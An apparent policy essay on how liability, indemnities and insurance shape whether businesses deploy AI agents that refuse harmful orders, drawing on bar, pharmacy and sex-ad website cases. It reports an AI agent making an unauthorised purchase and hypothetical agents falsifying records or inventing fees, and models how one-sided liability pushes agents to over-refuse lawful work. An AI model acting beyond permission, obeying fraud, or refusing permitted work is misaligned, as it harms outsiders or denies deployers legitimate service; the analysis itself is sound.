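California voids contract terms that exempt a party from responsibility for its own fraud, wilful injury or violation of law. In 2025, the state's Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* that a contract cannot cap damages for wilful injury either. OpenAI's liability cap has exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, and ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) confirms that the version in force since January keeps them. If the alarm company could prove that OpenAI sold the agent knowing that it falsified safety records, the company might recover the full $700,000. Its best evidence would be OpenAI's internal tests of how often the agent obeyed orders to falsify records.

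Laws that protect victims often leave the companies free to divide the loss between themselves. In the UK, a business cannot exclude liability for negligently killing or injuring someone. But in *Thompson v T Lohan*, a 1987 case about a fatal accident with a hired excavator, the Court of Appeal allowed the owner to pass its liability to the company that had hired the machine. The victim's widow had already been compensated, so the indemnity did not reduce what she received. The US bills that would void indemnities go further, because they would also control which company bears the loss after the victim has been compensated.

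### Microsoft's copyright promise

Microsoft uses an indemnity to give deployers a reason to keep safeguards switched on. Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, it defends business customers against copyright claims over what its AI services produce and pays any judgment against them, if they used the required safeguards. Microsoft extended this promise to its Azure OpenAI Service, which businesses use to build their own applications.

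Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lists what a business must do to qualify if it can configure the safeguards itself:

- **Instructions.** The application's standing instructions must tell the model to avoid copyright infringement.
- **Testing.** The business must test whether its application reproduces other people's content, deal with any significant problem and keep a report.
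- **Filters.** Azure applications that generate text or code must use a filter that detects protected material and another that blocks jailbreaks.

The business has to show Microsoft that it complied, and hand over its test report, only when it makes a claim. It has six months to adopt most new requirements. If the business chooses a faster setting that releases text before the filter has finished checking, Microsoft does not cover text that the filter later flags.

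OpenAI's copyright indemnity similarly excludes customers who "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant safety features. Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* includes a comparable condition from Google. These conditions can give customers a financial reason to keep safeguards on. A business that sees a 2% chance of a $1 million copyright judgment would value Microsoft's promise at about $20,000, and would lose that value if it switched off a required filter.

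The promise has this effect only on businesses that expect to qualify. Berry (2025), an analyst of Microsoft's licensing, argues that few customers will meet the conditions, and that complying with Microsoft's AI terms will probably require extra services, costs and staff training. Conditions for refusals would need to be simpler, perhaps only requiring the deployer to leave a standard setting unchanged.

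### Extending the promise to outsiders

A developer could agree to cover a deployer's losses when its agent harms a third party in a way nobody ordered. To qualify, the deployer would need to have given lawful instructions, left the agent's refusals switched on, and not overridden a refusal relevant to the harm. The agreement would have to exclude harm the deployer ordered, because otherwise a deployer could use the agent to commit fraud and have the developer pay for it.

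This would lower the minimum L at which the conscientious agent pays off for the deployer, as a complete legal defence would, but without taking compensation away from victims.

A conscientious agent would also make the promise cheaper to offer. Suppose one company in a hundred has the 100 harmful tasks from the worked example, and the agent itself would choose the harmful means in all of them. With the conscientious agent, 20 of those tasks go ahead and the developer expects to pay $120,000, which is 1.2 cents a task when spread over all the tasks at the hundred companies. With a compliant agent, the promise would cost 6 cents a task.

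Buyers could therefore treat a developer's generous, low-priced promise to pay for its agent's failures as evidence that the agent refuses reliably. The promise would help with the problem in De Chiara and colleagues' model, where developers do not invest in improvements that users cannot see. A developer that has to pay for its agent's failures gains from reducing them, even if buyers never examine a test result.

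Before offering the promise, a developer would need to know whether the safeguards were on. This is fairly easy when the developer hosts the agent. Microsoft, for example, requires customers to seek approval before they modify its guardrails. If the agent runs on the deployer's own machines, the developer would need tamper-proof records of the settings.

The developer would also need to see the deployer's instructions, to tell whether the deployer ordered the agent to lie or just set it a target. Microsoft processes customers' data to monitor for uses that violate its terms, but does not make their prompts available to OpenAI or the other companies whose models it sells. The developer that trained the agent to refuse may therefore be unable to check a claim, and the cloud company that hosts the agent may be in a better position to make the promise.

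Judging whether the agent caused harm is harder than detecting copied text. A copyright filter can compare an output with known works, but checking whether an agent invented a fee requires the customer's contract. Microsoft's approach would help because the deployer could supply the contract and the complete log when it makes a claim. The developer would then have to investigate only the claims, not every conversation.

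An insurer would also have to price the risk that a safeguard fails while switched on. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) gives the example of Operator, an early OpenAI agent that bought a reporter $31.43 worth of eggs without permission. OpenAI had designed the agent to ask before taking irreversible actions such as purchases.

### AI exclusions in ordinary insurance

Businesses usually have general liability insurance, which covers injuries, property damage and a few other harms such as defamation. Many American insurers use standard wording from Verisk, which in January 2026 introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. The broadest clause applies to injuries and property damage as well as defamation. If the alarm company's policy contained it, the insurer could refuse to pay any of the tenant's $1 million.

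An exclusion gives a solvent deployer more reason to buy a conscientious agent, because it pays more of each award itself. In the worked example, losing the insurance would raise L from 3% to 6%. But if the alarm company has only $100,000, the exclusion mostly hurts the tenant, who would have to rely on the developer for the rest.

Exclusions may also matter when a manager orders the harm. California prohibits insurers from covering a company's own wilful acts, but courts there have allowed employers to insure against liability for an employee's wilful act. Head office may therefore have cover for a fire that its manager's fraud made possible. An AI exclusion could remove that cover, which would give head office more reason to want an agent that refuses its managers' harmful orders.

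General liability policies do not usually cover purely financial loss, such as that caused by the invented cancellation fee. To cover it, a company would need professional liability insurance or a policy written for AI.

### New policies and certification

In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began offering AI insurance through Lloyd's of London. Armilla tests an AI tool before insuring it, and the policy can pay for claims if the tool later performs worse than expected. A fall in a chatbot's accuracy from 95% to 85% might trigger a payout, but a single wrong answer would not. An insurer could use refusal rates as a baseline in the same way, which would protect a deployer whose agent refused harmful work less often after an update. Such a policy would not discourage anyone from buying an agent that had never refused, because that agent would be performing as expected.

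The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup, combines insurance with AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents. The standard includes testing for harmful outputs, so insurers could use it to charge less for agents that refuse harmful work. To affect deployers' choices properly, the tests would also have to check whether agents refuse orders that would profit the deployer but harm outsiders, because many ordinary safety tests focus on leaks, errors and attacks that hurt the deployer itself.

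No insurer appears to publish premiums that vary with how often an agent refuses harmful orders. O'Keefe and colleagues write that it is not yet clear whether insurers selling AI policies can gather the data to design better incentives.

Developers' terms could make this data harder to collect. Google Cloud allows customers to benchmark its services themselves, but they can't let a third party do it. A deployer might therefore need Google's consent before letting an insurer test its agent. A customer that publishes its own results must include everything needed to repeat the test, and developers could then easily train their agents on the insurer's questions.

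### Flat and risk-rated premiums

Insurance reduces a deployer's reason to prevent harm only if the premium does not depend on how much harm the deployer is likely to cause. In the worked example, each completed harmful task leads to an expected award of $6,000, of which the deployer owes half. If insurance covers half of the deployer's share, the insurer expects to pay $1,500 per task, or $150,000 in total with the compliant agent and $30,000 with the conscientious one.

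With a flat premium, the deployer pays the same whichever agent it uses. The insurer gets the $120,000 difference, and L stays at 3%. If the premium matches the expected payments for each agent, the deployer saves the $120,000 by choosing the conscientious one, and L is 6%, the same as without insurance.

The table shows how much the deployer gains or loses by choosing the conscientious agent, ignoring the insurer's running costs and profit.

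| Insurance | L | Harmful task earns $500 | Harmful task earns $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cover at a flat premium | 0% | Loses $55,000 | Loses $415,000 |
| Half cover at a flat premium | 3% | Gains $65,000 | Loses $295,000 |
| Premium matched to the expected harm | 6% | Gains $185,000 | Loses $175,000 |
| Matched premium, and an indemnity returns the developer's half | 12% | Gains $425,000 | Gains $65,000 |

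If insurance covers the whole loss at a flat premium, the compliant agent is the better purchase even for a deployer that earns only $500 from each harm. Risk-rated insurance restores the incentive to buy an agent that refuses harmful work, but L reaches 12% only when the contract also makes the deployer bear the developer's half of the award.

Matching the premium to the agent is not enough to make a harmful company switch to the conscientious agent if the insurer cannot tell which companies are harmful. Suppose again that one company in a hundred is harmful. The average expected payment per company is $1,500 with the compliant agent and $300 with the conscientious one. If premiums match these averages, the harmful company would save only $1,200 by switching, instead of $120,000. Switching would cost it about $15,000, not counting the lost profits from harm.

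The insurer therefore has to consider what each company does with its agent. Past claims are one guide, and at the worked example's volume an insurer could soon tell from them which agent a harmful company was using. At a tenth of that volume, the chance of at least one successful claim in a year would be about 72% with the compliant agent and 23% with the conscientious one. One year's claims would be a poor guide, and the insurer would have to inspect refusal logs or plant test orders.

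A deductible, the part of each claim that the deployer pays itself, is simpler. The deployer's half of each $50,000 award is $25,000. A $20,000 deductible would keep L at 4.8% even if the insurer charged a flat premium and knew nothing about the agent. But this works only if the deployer can afford the deductible on every claim.

### Whether insurers will improve conduct

O'Keefe and colleagues report that some participants at the law-following AI workshop doubted that insurers would price AI risk well, citing the record of cyber insurance. These participants argued that liability makes insured companies safer only if insurers price the risk accurately or actively help to reduce it. Cyber insurers had the same opportunity but do not seem to have improved security practices. The proceedings describe cybersecurity as "arguably" similar in structure to AI.

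Trout explains more generally why insurers may not fully prevent carelessness. They can set premiums by risk, choose whom to cover, monitor policyholders and limit losses after an incident, but monitoring and risk modelling cost money, so some carelessness remains. An insurer that pays for safety research also helps its competitors. If it imposes a strict safety code, policyholders may object or leave, and the insurer could face liability for its advice.

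Trout uses nuclear power as the favourable example. American nuclear operators must carry insurance, and a single pool provides their third-party liability cover. The pool's engineers inspect plants regularly, and operators cannot avoid its recommendations by switching to another insurer. The industry also has its own inspection body, which one of the industry's mutual insurers requires members to join. That body once told a company's board and the federal regulator about warnings that had gone unheeded at a plant, and the company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

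Trout expects insurers of catastrophic AI risks to behave similarly, because they would have to pool their funds and cover would be compulsory. Insurance for everyday agents looks more like cyber insurance. Deployers can choose among competing insurers or go without cover. A company that profits from harm therefore has an incentive to choose the insurer that scrutinizes it least.

Thousands of deployers may use the same AI model, so an insurer can spread the cost of testing the model's refusals across all of them, whereas it has to assess each company's corporate security separately. The insurer would still need to check each deployer's instructions and modifications, and repeat the tests after updates. One faulty update to a shared model could also produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once.

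An insurer that cannot accurately adjust its premiums for an agent's refusals could use Microsoft's method and make cover conditional on them. It would pay only if the deployer kept refusals switched on and used an agent that had passed a test of whether it refuses harmful orders. A competing insurer could win customers by dropping the condition, so lawmakers would probably have to make both the insurance and the condition compulsory.

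## What happened when people were made liable for failing to refuse

No liability rule for AI agents has been in force long enough to measure its effect on which agents businesses buy. The closest evidence comes from bars, pharmacies and websites in the United States, where the law has penalised suppliers for serving customers they should have turned away. These suppliers are gatekeepers in Kraakman's sense. Like a developer, each can refuse a customer who might do harm, and the customer, like a deployer, can look for a supplier that won't refuse.

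### Bars and drunk drivers

Dram shop laws make a bar liable if it serves somebody who is drunk or under age and that person then injures someone else. The victim can sue both the bar and the drinker. If the drinker was an adult, the victim has to show that the server knew or should have known that he was drunk. Until the 1970s, most state courts treated the drinker as the only cause of the injury, so the bar owed nothing even if it had served him illegally.

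*Effects of Dram Shop Liability and Enhanced Overservice Law Enforcement Initiatives* (Rammohan, Hahn and colleagues, 2011), the main review of the evidence, covers 11 studies, six of which measured deaths in alcohol-related crashes. Dram shop liability was associated with 3.7% to 11.3% fewer deaths, with a median of 6.4%. Nearly all the studies compared American states over overlapping periods, so their results are not fully independent. Two studies of self-reported binge drinking found only small falls that could have been due to chance, so it is unclear how much people's drinking changed.

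Texas provides a clearer before-and-after comparison. Nobody had established that a bar there could be liable until the families of people killed in crashes brought two well-publicised lawsuits, in January 1983 and November 1984. *Effects of Alcoholic Beverage Server Liability on Traffic Crash Injuries* (Wagenaar and Holder, 1991) compared night-time single-vehicle crashes, which often involve alcohol, in Texas and the other 47 contiguous states before and after each suit. Crashes fell by 6.6% after the first suit and by another 5.3% after the second. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.5% to 11% and from 0.4% to 10%, so the true effects could be very small.

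An earlier government report on the same research, *Alcoholic Beverage Server Liability and the Reduction of Alcohol-Related Problems* (Holder, Wagenaar and colleagues, 1990), found that crashes fell when the families filed the suits, years before the Texas Supreme Court accepted this kind of liability in 1987. The analysis allowed for a new drink-driving law, compulsory seat belts and a higher drinking age. A lasting reduction fitted the data better than one that faded as the news coverage died down. Bar owners seem to have responded to the damages they expected, since no higher court had yet confirmed that they owed any.

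The same report includes a survey of bars and restaurants. In states with high liability, 50% said they refused drunk customers more than once or twice a month, compared with 34% in states with low liability. In the high-liability states, 9% offered cheap-drink promotions, compared with 30% in the low-liability states. These figures are weak evidence because 11.7% of those contacted replied. But the result on promotions suggests that a supplier can reduce harm without judging each customer. A deployer could do something similar by dropping a sales target that encourages its agent to lie.

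Staff training was equally common in both groups of states. If that is right, liability changed how often bars refused customers without changing how often they trained staff, and a legal defence based on training would reward bars for training staff rather than for refusing customers. Texas created such a defence in 1987, giving immunity to bars that require their staff to attend approved courses. Holder and colleagues favour such rewards over high liability alone, but they did not measure whether the immunity made bars safer.

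Insurance may also have weakened the incentive to refuse. Holder and colleagues describe insurance pools in which careful bars subsidised risky ones, and insurers that gave discounts for proof of training without assessing the bar itself. Rammohan and colleagues found no evidence on whether insurance made bars less careful.

By January 2009, 44 states and the District of Columbia had dram shop laws, according to Carrier Management (2013), but many legislatures had capped damages or required stronger proof. Most of the studies predate the caps of the late 1990s, so the 6.4% figure may overstate how many lives the laws save now.

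Rammohan and colleagues also reviewed two trials in which police stepped up enforcement of the ban on serving drunk customers and sent in actors pretending to be drunk. In a Michigan county, bars served the actors less often, and fewer arrested drunk drivers named those bars as the place of their last drink. In Washington State, bars under stricter enforcement served the actors 82.6% more often than comparison bars, yet drink-driving arrests linked to them fell by 31.2%. Results from planted test orders for AI agents could be misleading in the same way, so testers should compare them with records of actual harm.

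### Pharmacies and opioids

American pharmacists must check that an opioid prescription is valid and for a legitimate medical use, and regulators can shut down a pharmacy that ignores this duty. Pharmacies are useful evidence because some customers want a supplier that does not refuse, but the parallel is imperfect because many of the people harmed are the customers themselves rather than outsiders.

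Janssen and Zhang (2023), in *Retail Pharmacies and Drug Diversion during the Opioid Epidemic*, found that independent pharmacies sold 39.1% more opioids than chains, and 60.5% more OxyContin. Location does not explain the whole difference. In the working-paper version, Janssen and Zhang (2020) found that when chains bought independent pharmacies, opioid sales at the same locations fell by 31.7%.

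Independents could have sold more because they had more patients in pain. To test this, Janssen and Zhang used a 2010 change to OxyContin that made the pills harder to abuse but just as effective as medicine. The sales gap between independents and chains then narrowed, mainly because independents sold less. Janssen and Zhang conclude that non-medical demand accounted for at least a third of the OxyContin gap.

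Independent pharmacies sold more OxyContin when they had more competitors nearby, and this pattern disappeared once the pills became harder to abuse. Janssen and Zhang cite similar findings about vehicle inspections, where competition gives garages a reason to be lenient. Competition might favour compliant AI agents in a similar way.

They suggest that independents also have less to lose if regulators catch them, and know less about their patients' histories. In the four states that began requiring pharmacists to check a shared prescription database, the OxyContin gap narrowed by about 15%. Better information seems to help suppliers refuse the right customers, but most of the gap remained.

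Gui, Qin and Xiao (2025), in *Anatomy of Opioid Diversion*, studied pharmacy closures in ten states from 2008 to 2010. After a pharmacy closed, opioid shipments within five miles of it fell by 5%, while shipments to its local rivals rose by only about 1%. They reason that genuine patients could easily switch to another pharmacy, so the missing sales must have been for non-medical use. They estimate that more than half of the opioids shipped to pharmacies in these states went to non-medical use, and that about 8% of pharmacies were very likely to be supplying it.

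That reasoning assumes that neighbouring pharmacies did not start refusing genuine patients. If a nearby closure made pharmacists nervous enough to turn away people in real pain, the lost treatment would appear in the study as a reduction in abuse. Neither research team measured how often pharmacists refuse valid prescriptions, so these studies cannot show how much over-refusal the penalties caused. Over-refusal does seem to happen. In 2020, patients with chronic pain sued CVS and Walgreens, alleging that the chains' refusals discriminated against disabled people.

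Gui and colleagues also simulated closing the ten most suspicious pharmacies in every county. Non-medical supply from pharmacies fell by more than a quarter. People also became less likely to get opioids from a pharmacy for non-medical use, but the black market offset over a third of that drop. Black-market users may end up taking heroin or fentanyl, which are more dangerous. In some rural counties, the closures would have left genuine patients with no pharmacy nearby.

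Gui and colleagues report that Soliman (2023) found even more displacement. Closing a pharmacy hardly changed the total amount of opioids sold within 100 miles, and the share of pharmacies with suspicious orders rose by 8%.

### Websites and sex trafficking

Until 2018, a federal law known as Section 230 protected websites from most liability for what their users posted. The Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, or FOSTA, removed this protection for sites that knowingly assist, facilitate or support sex trafficking. It also made it a crime to run a site with the intent to promote prostitution.

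Congress passed FOSTA on 21 March 2018. Two days later, Craigslist closed its personals section in the United States, saying it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. Most of the section's ads were for commercial sex, but people only looking for a date lost it too. On 6 April the government seized Backpage, the largest site for sex ads, in a case that did not depend on the new law. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by Congress's audit office, concludes that nobody can separate FOSTA's effects on the market from those of the seizure.

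In *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*, Zeng, Smith and Danaher (2022) examined the two shutdowns together in 153 cities, testing whether outcomes changed more where the two sites had carried more sex ads per person. They found no effect on prostitution arrests, reported trafficking cases, rapes or killings of women. Within six months, the number of ads nationally had almost recovered, and about 75% of the growth on other sites was on sites outside the United States. The trafficking figures cover only reported cases, so the study does not rule out some reduction in trafficking.

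Brookings' *The Politics of Section 230 Reform* cites studies suggesting that FOSTA probably put sex workers in more danger, because they lost sites they had used to advertise and communicate, and some had to work on the street. Zeng and colleagues did not find a rise in violence, but crime totals for a whole city could easily miss harm to a small group.

The replacement sites were also harder to police. Backpage had generally answered legal requests for information, whereas getting evidence from a foreign site can take months or years. According to GAO, the FBI wrote in a 2019 document that its ability to find victims and traffickers had fallen significantly. The head of childsafe.ai, a company that monitors this market, told GAO that, unlike Backpage, the new sites may not be able to afford staff to screen ads.

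All this happened even though the new law was hardly used. By March 2021, prosecutors had brought one case under FOSTA's provision for aggravated offences, and no court had awarded damages under it. Craigslist, like the Texas bars, acted because it feared liability.

### Why the results differed

Dram shop liability seems to have reduced harm overall, but closing pharmacies and websites moved much of the harm elsewhere. Three differences between the cases help explain why.

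| Supplier | Can it recognise a harmful request? | Where can a refused customer go? | What does a wrongly refused customer lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar | Often, from the customer's behaviour | Another bar under the same law, or home | A drink |
| Pharmacy | Sometimes, with access to prescription records | Another pharmacy or the black market | Pain relief |
| Website with sex ads | Rarely, from the ad alone | Another site, often abroad | Income, contacts and perhaps safety |

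Bar staff can miss the signs of drunkenness, but they can talk to a customer and count his drinks. Website operators have little more than the ad to judge by, and Justice Department officials told GAO that ads rarely, if ever, indicate trafficking. Cautious operators therefore had to remove lawful ads along with harmful ones.

Rammohan and colleagues found no evidence on whether drinkers who were refused service moved to places with less supervision. But the crash figures cover whole states, so they include anyone who did, and any such moves were not enough to cancel the benefit.

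The effect of liability also depends on how much of the market it covers. In 2010, under pressure from 17 state attorneys general, Craigslist closed its adult services section, and Backpage became the market leader. Zeng and colleagues describe similar patterns in other illegal markets, where closing one or two large sites for pirated films or drugs mostly sent users to the remaining sites. Authorities had more success when they blocked many piracy sites at once or arrested many drug sellers. Holding only a few leading AI developers liable would probably have limited effects because users could switch to other developers.

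### How one-sided liability causes over-refusal

None of these laws made suppliers liable for refusing customers they should have served. A bar that turns someone away at least loses the profit on a drink. Craigslist let people post personal ads for free, so closing the section cost it little direct revenue, even though some users lost a lot.

The same thing could happen with AI agents. Suppose a developer earns 5 cents a task, is liable for every successful claim and cannot recover what it pays from its customers. As in the worked example, it expects to pay $6,000 for each harmful task its agent completes. The developer would then make more money by training the agent to refuse any request with more than a 1 in 120,000 chance of being harmful.

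A false refusal costs the deployer $20 and a completed harm costs outsiders $50,000, so the agent should refuse only when the chance of harm is above about 1 in 2,500. The developer sets the threshold about 48 times lower, which is far too cautious.

More generally, let p be the chance that a request is harmful. The developer expects to pay a share s of the harm H, and bears a share w of the cost c of a false refusal. Ignoring the few cents it earns from the task, it does best to refuse when

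p s H > (1 − p) w c

If everyone's losses are counted, the agent should refuse when p H > (1 − p) c. The two rules match only if s equals w, meaning the developer bears the same fraction of the cost of both mistakes. In the example, s is 12%, so the developer should bear about $2.40 of each $20 false refusal. If it bore the whole $20, it would refuse only when the chance of harm was above about 1 in 300, and too many harmful tasks would go ahead.

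Customers who lose out when an agent refuses lawful work can shift some of that loss to the developer by paying less or leaving. Businesses give an agent thousands of tasks, so they are likely to notice frequent false refusals and complain. This pressure is weaker if every developer faces the same one-sided liability and becomes too cautious, because customers then have no better alternative. Making liability cover the whole market reduces displacement but also makes over-refusal more likely to last, which hardly matters in bars, where a wrongly refused customer only misses a drink.

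### How AI agents compare

AI agents are better placed than websites to recognise harmful requests. An order to log inspections that nobody carried out is suspicious in itself, and an agent with access to the company's files can check whether the visits took place. It can also ask the manager about the order before deciding. But an agent that is told to quote the $600 fee and cannot see the contract can't judge the request much better than a website can judge an ad. Giving agents access to relevant records could help, as the prescription database helped pharmacists, but it would also expose more private information to them.

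Displacement is likely to be a bigger problem for AI agents than for bars, because a deployer can switch to a rival agent in minutes, or download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines. A downloaded model is in one respect easier to hide than a sex-advertising site, because the company running it doesn't need to attract the public. A sex-advertising site has to be easy for customers to find, which also makes it easy for the police to find.

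Using a different model is also usually legal, while buying drugs on the black market is illegal and dangerous. If about a third of refused tasks moved to another agent, the 80 refusals in the worked example would prevent around 53 harms. The share that moves could be much higher when the deployer earns $5,000 from each harm.

However, deployers are easier to hold liable than many of the customers in these cases. A trafficker who moves to a foreign site may be anonymous, but the alarm company is an identifiable business with assets, so a victim can still sue it after it switches agents.

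Victims of the alarm company may be harder to help than victims of drunk drivers, because the company's customers may never discover the lie. Someone hurt in a crash knows it, and the police usually investigate. Dram shop liability reduced deaths when the harm was obvious and the bar was easy to identify, so its success is stronger evidence about agents that endanger people physically than about agents that deceive customers out of small sums.

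If AI developers respond to liability as pharmacies did, the large ones will probably refuse more work, while smaller ones with less to lose will compete for the customers the large ones turn away.
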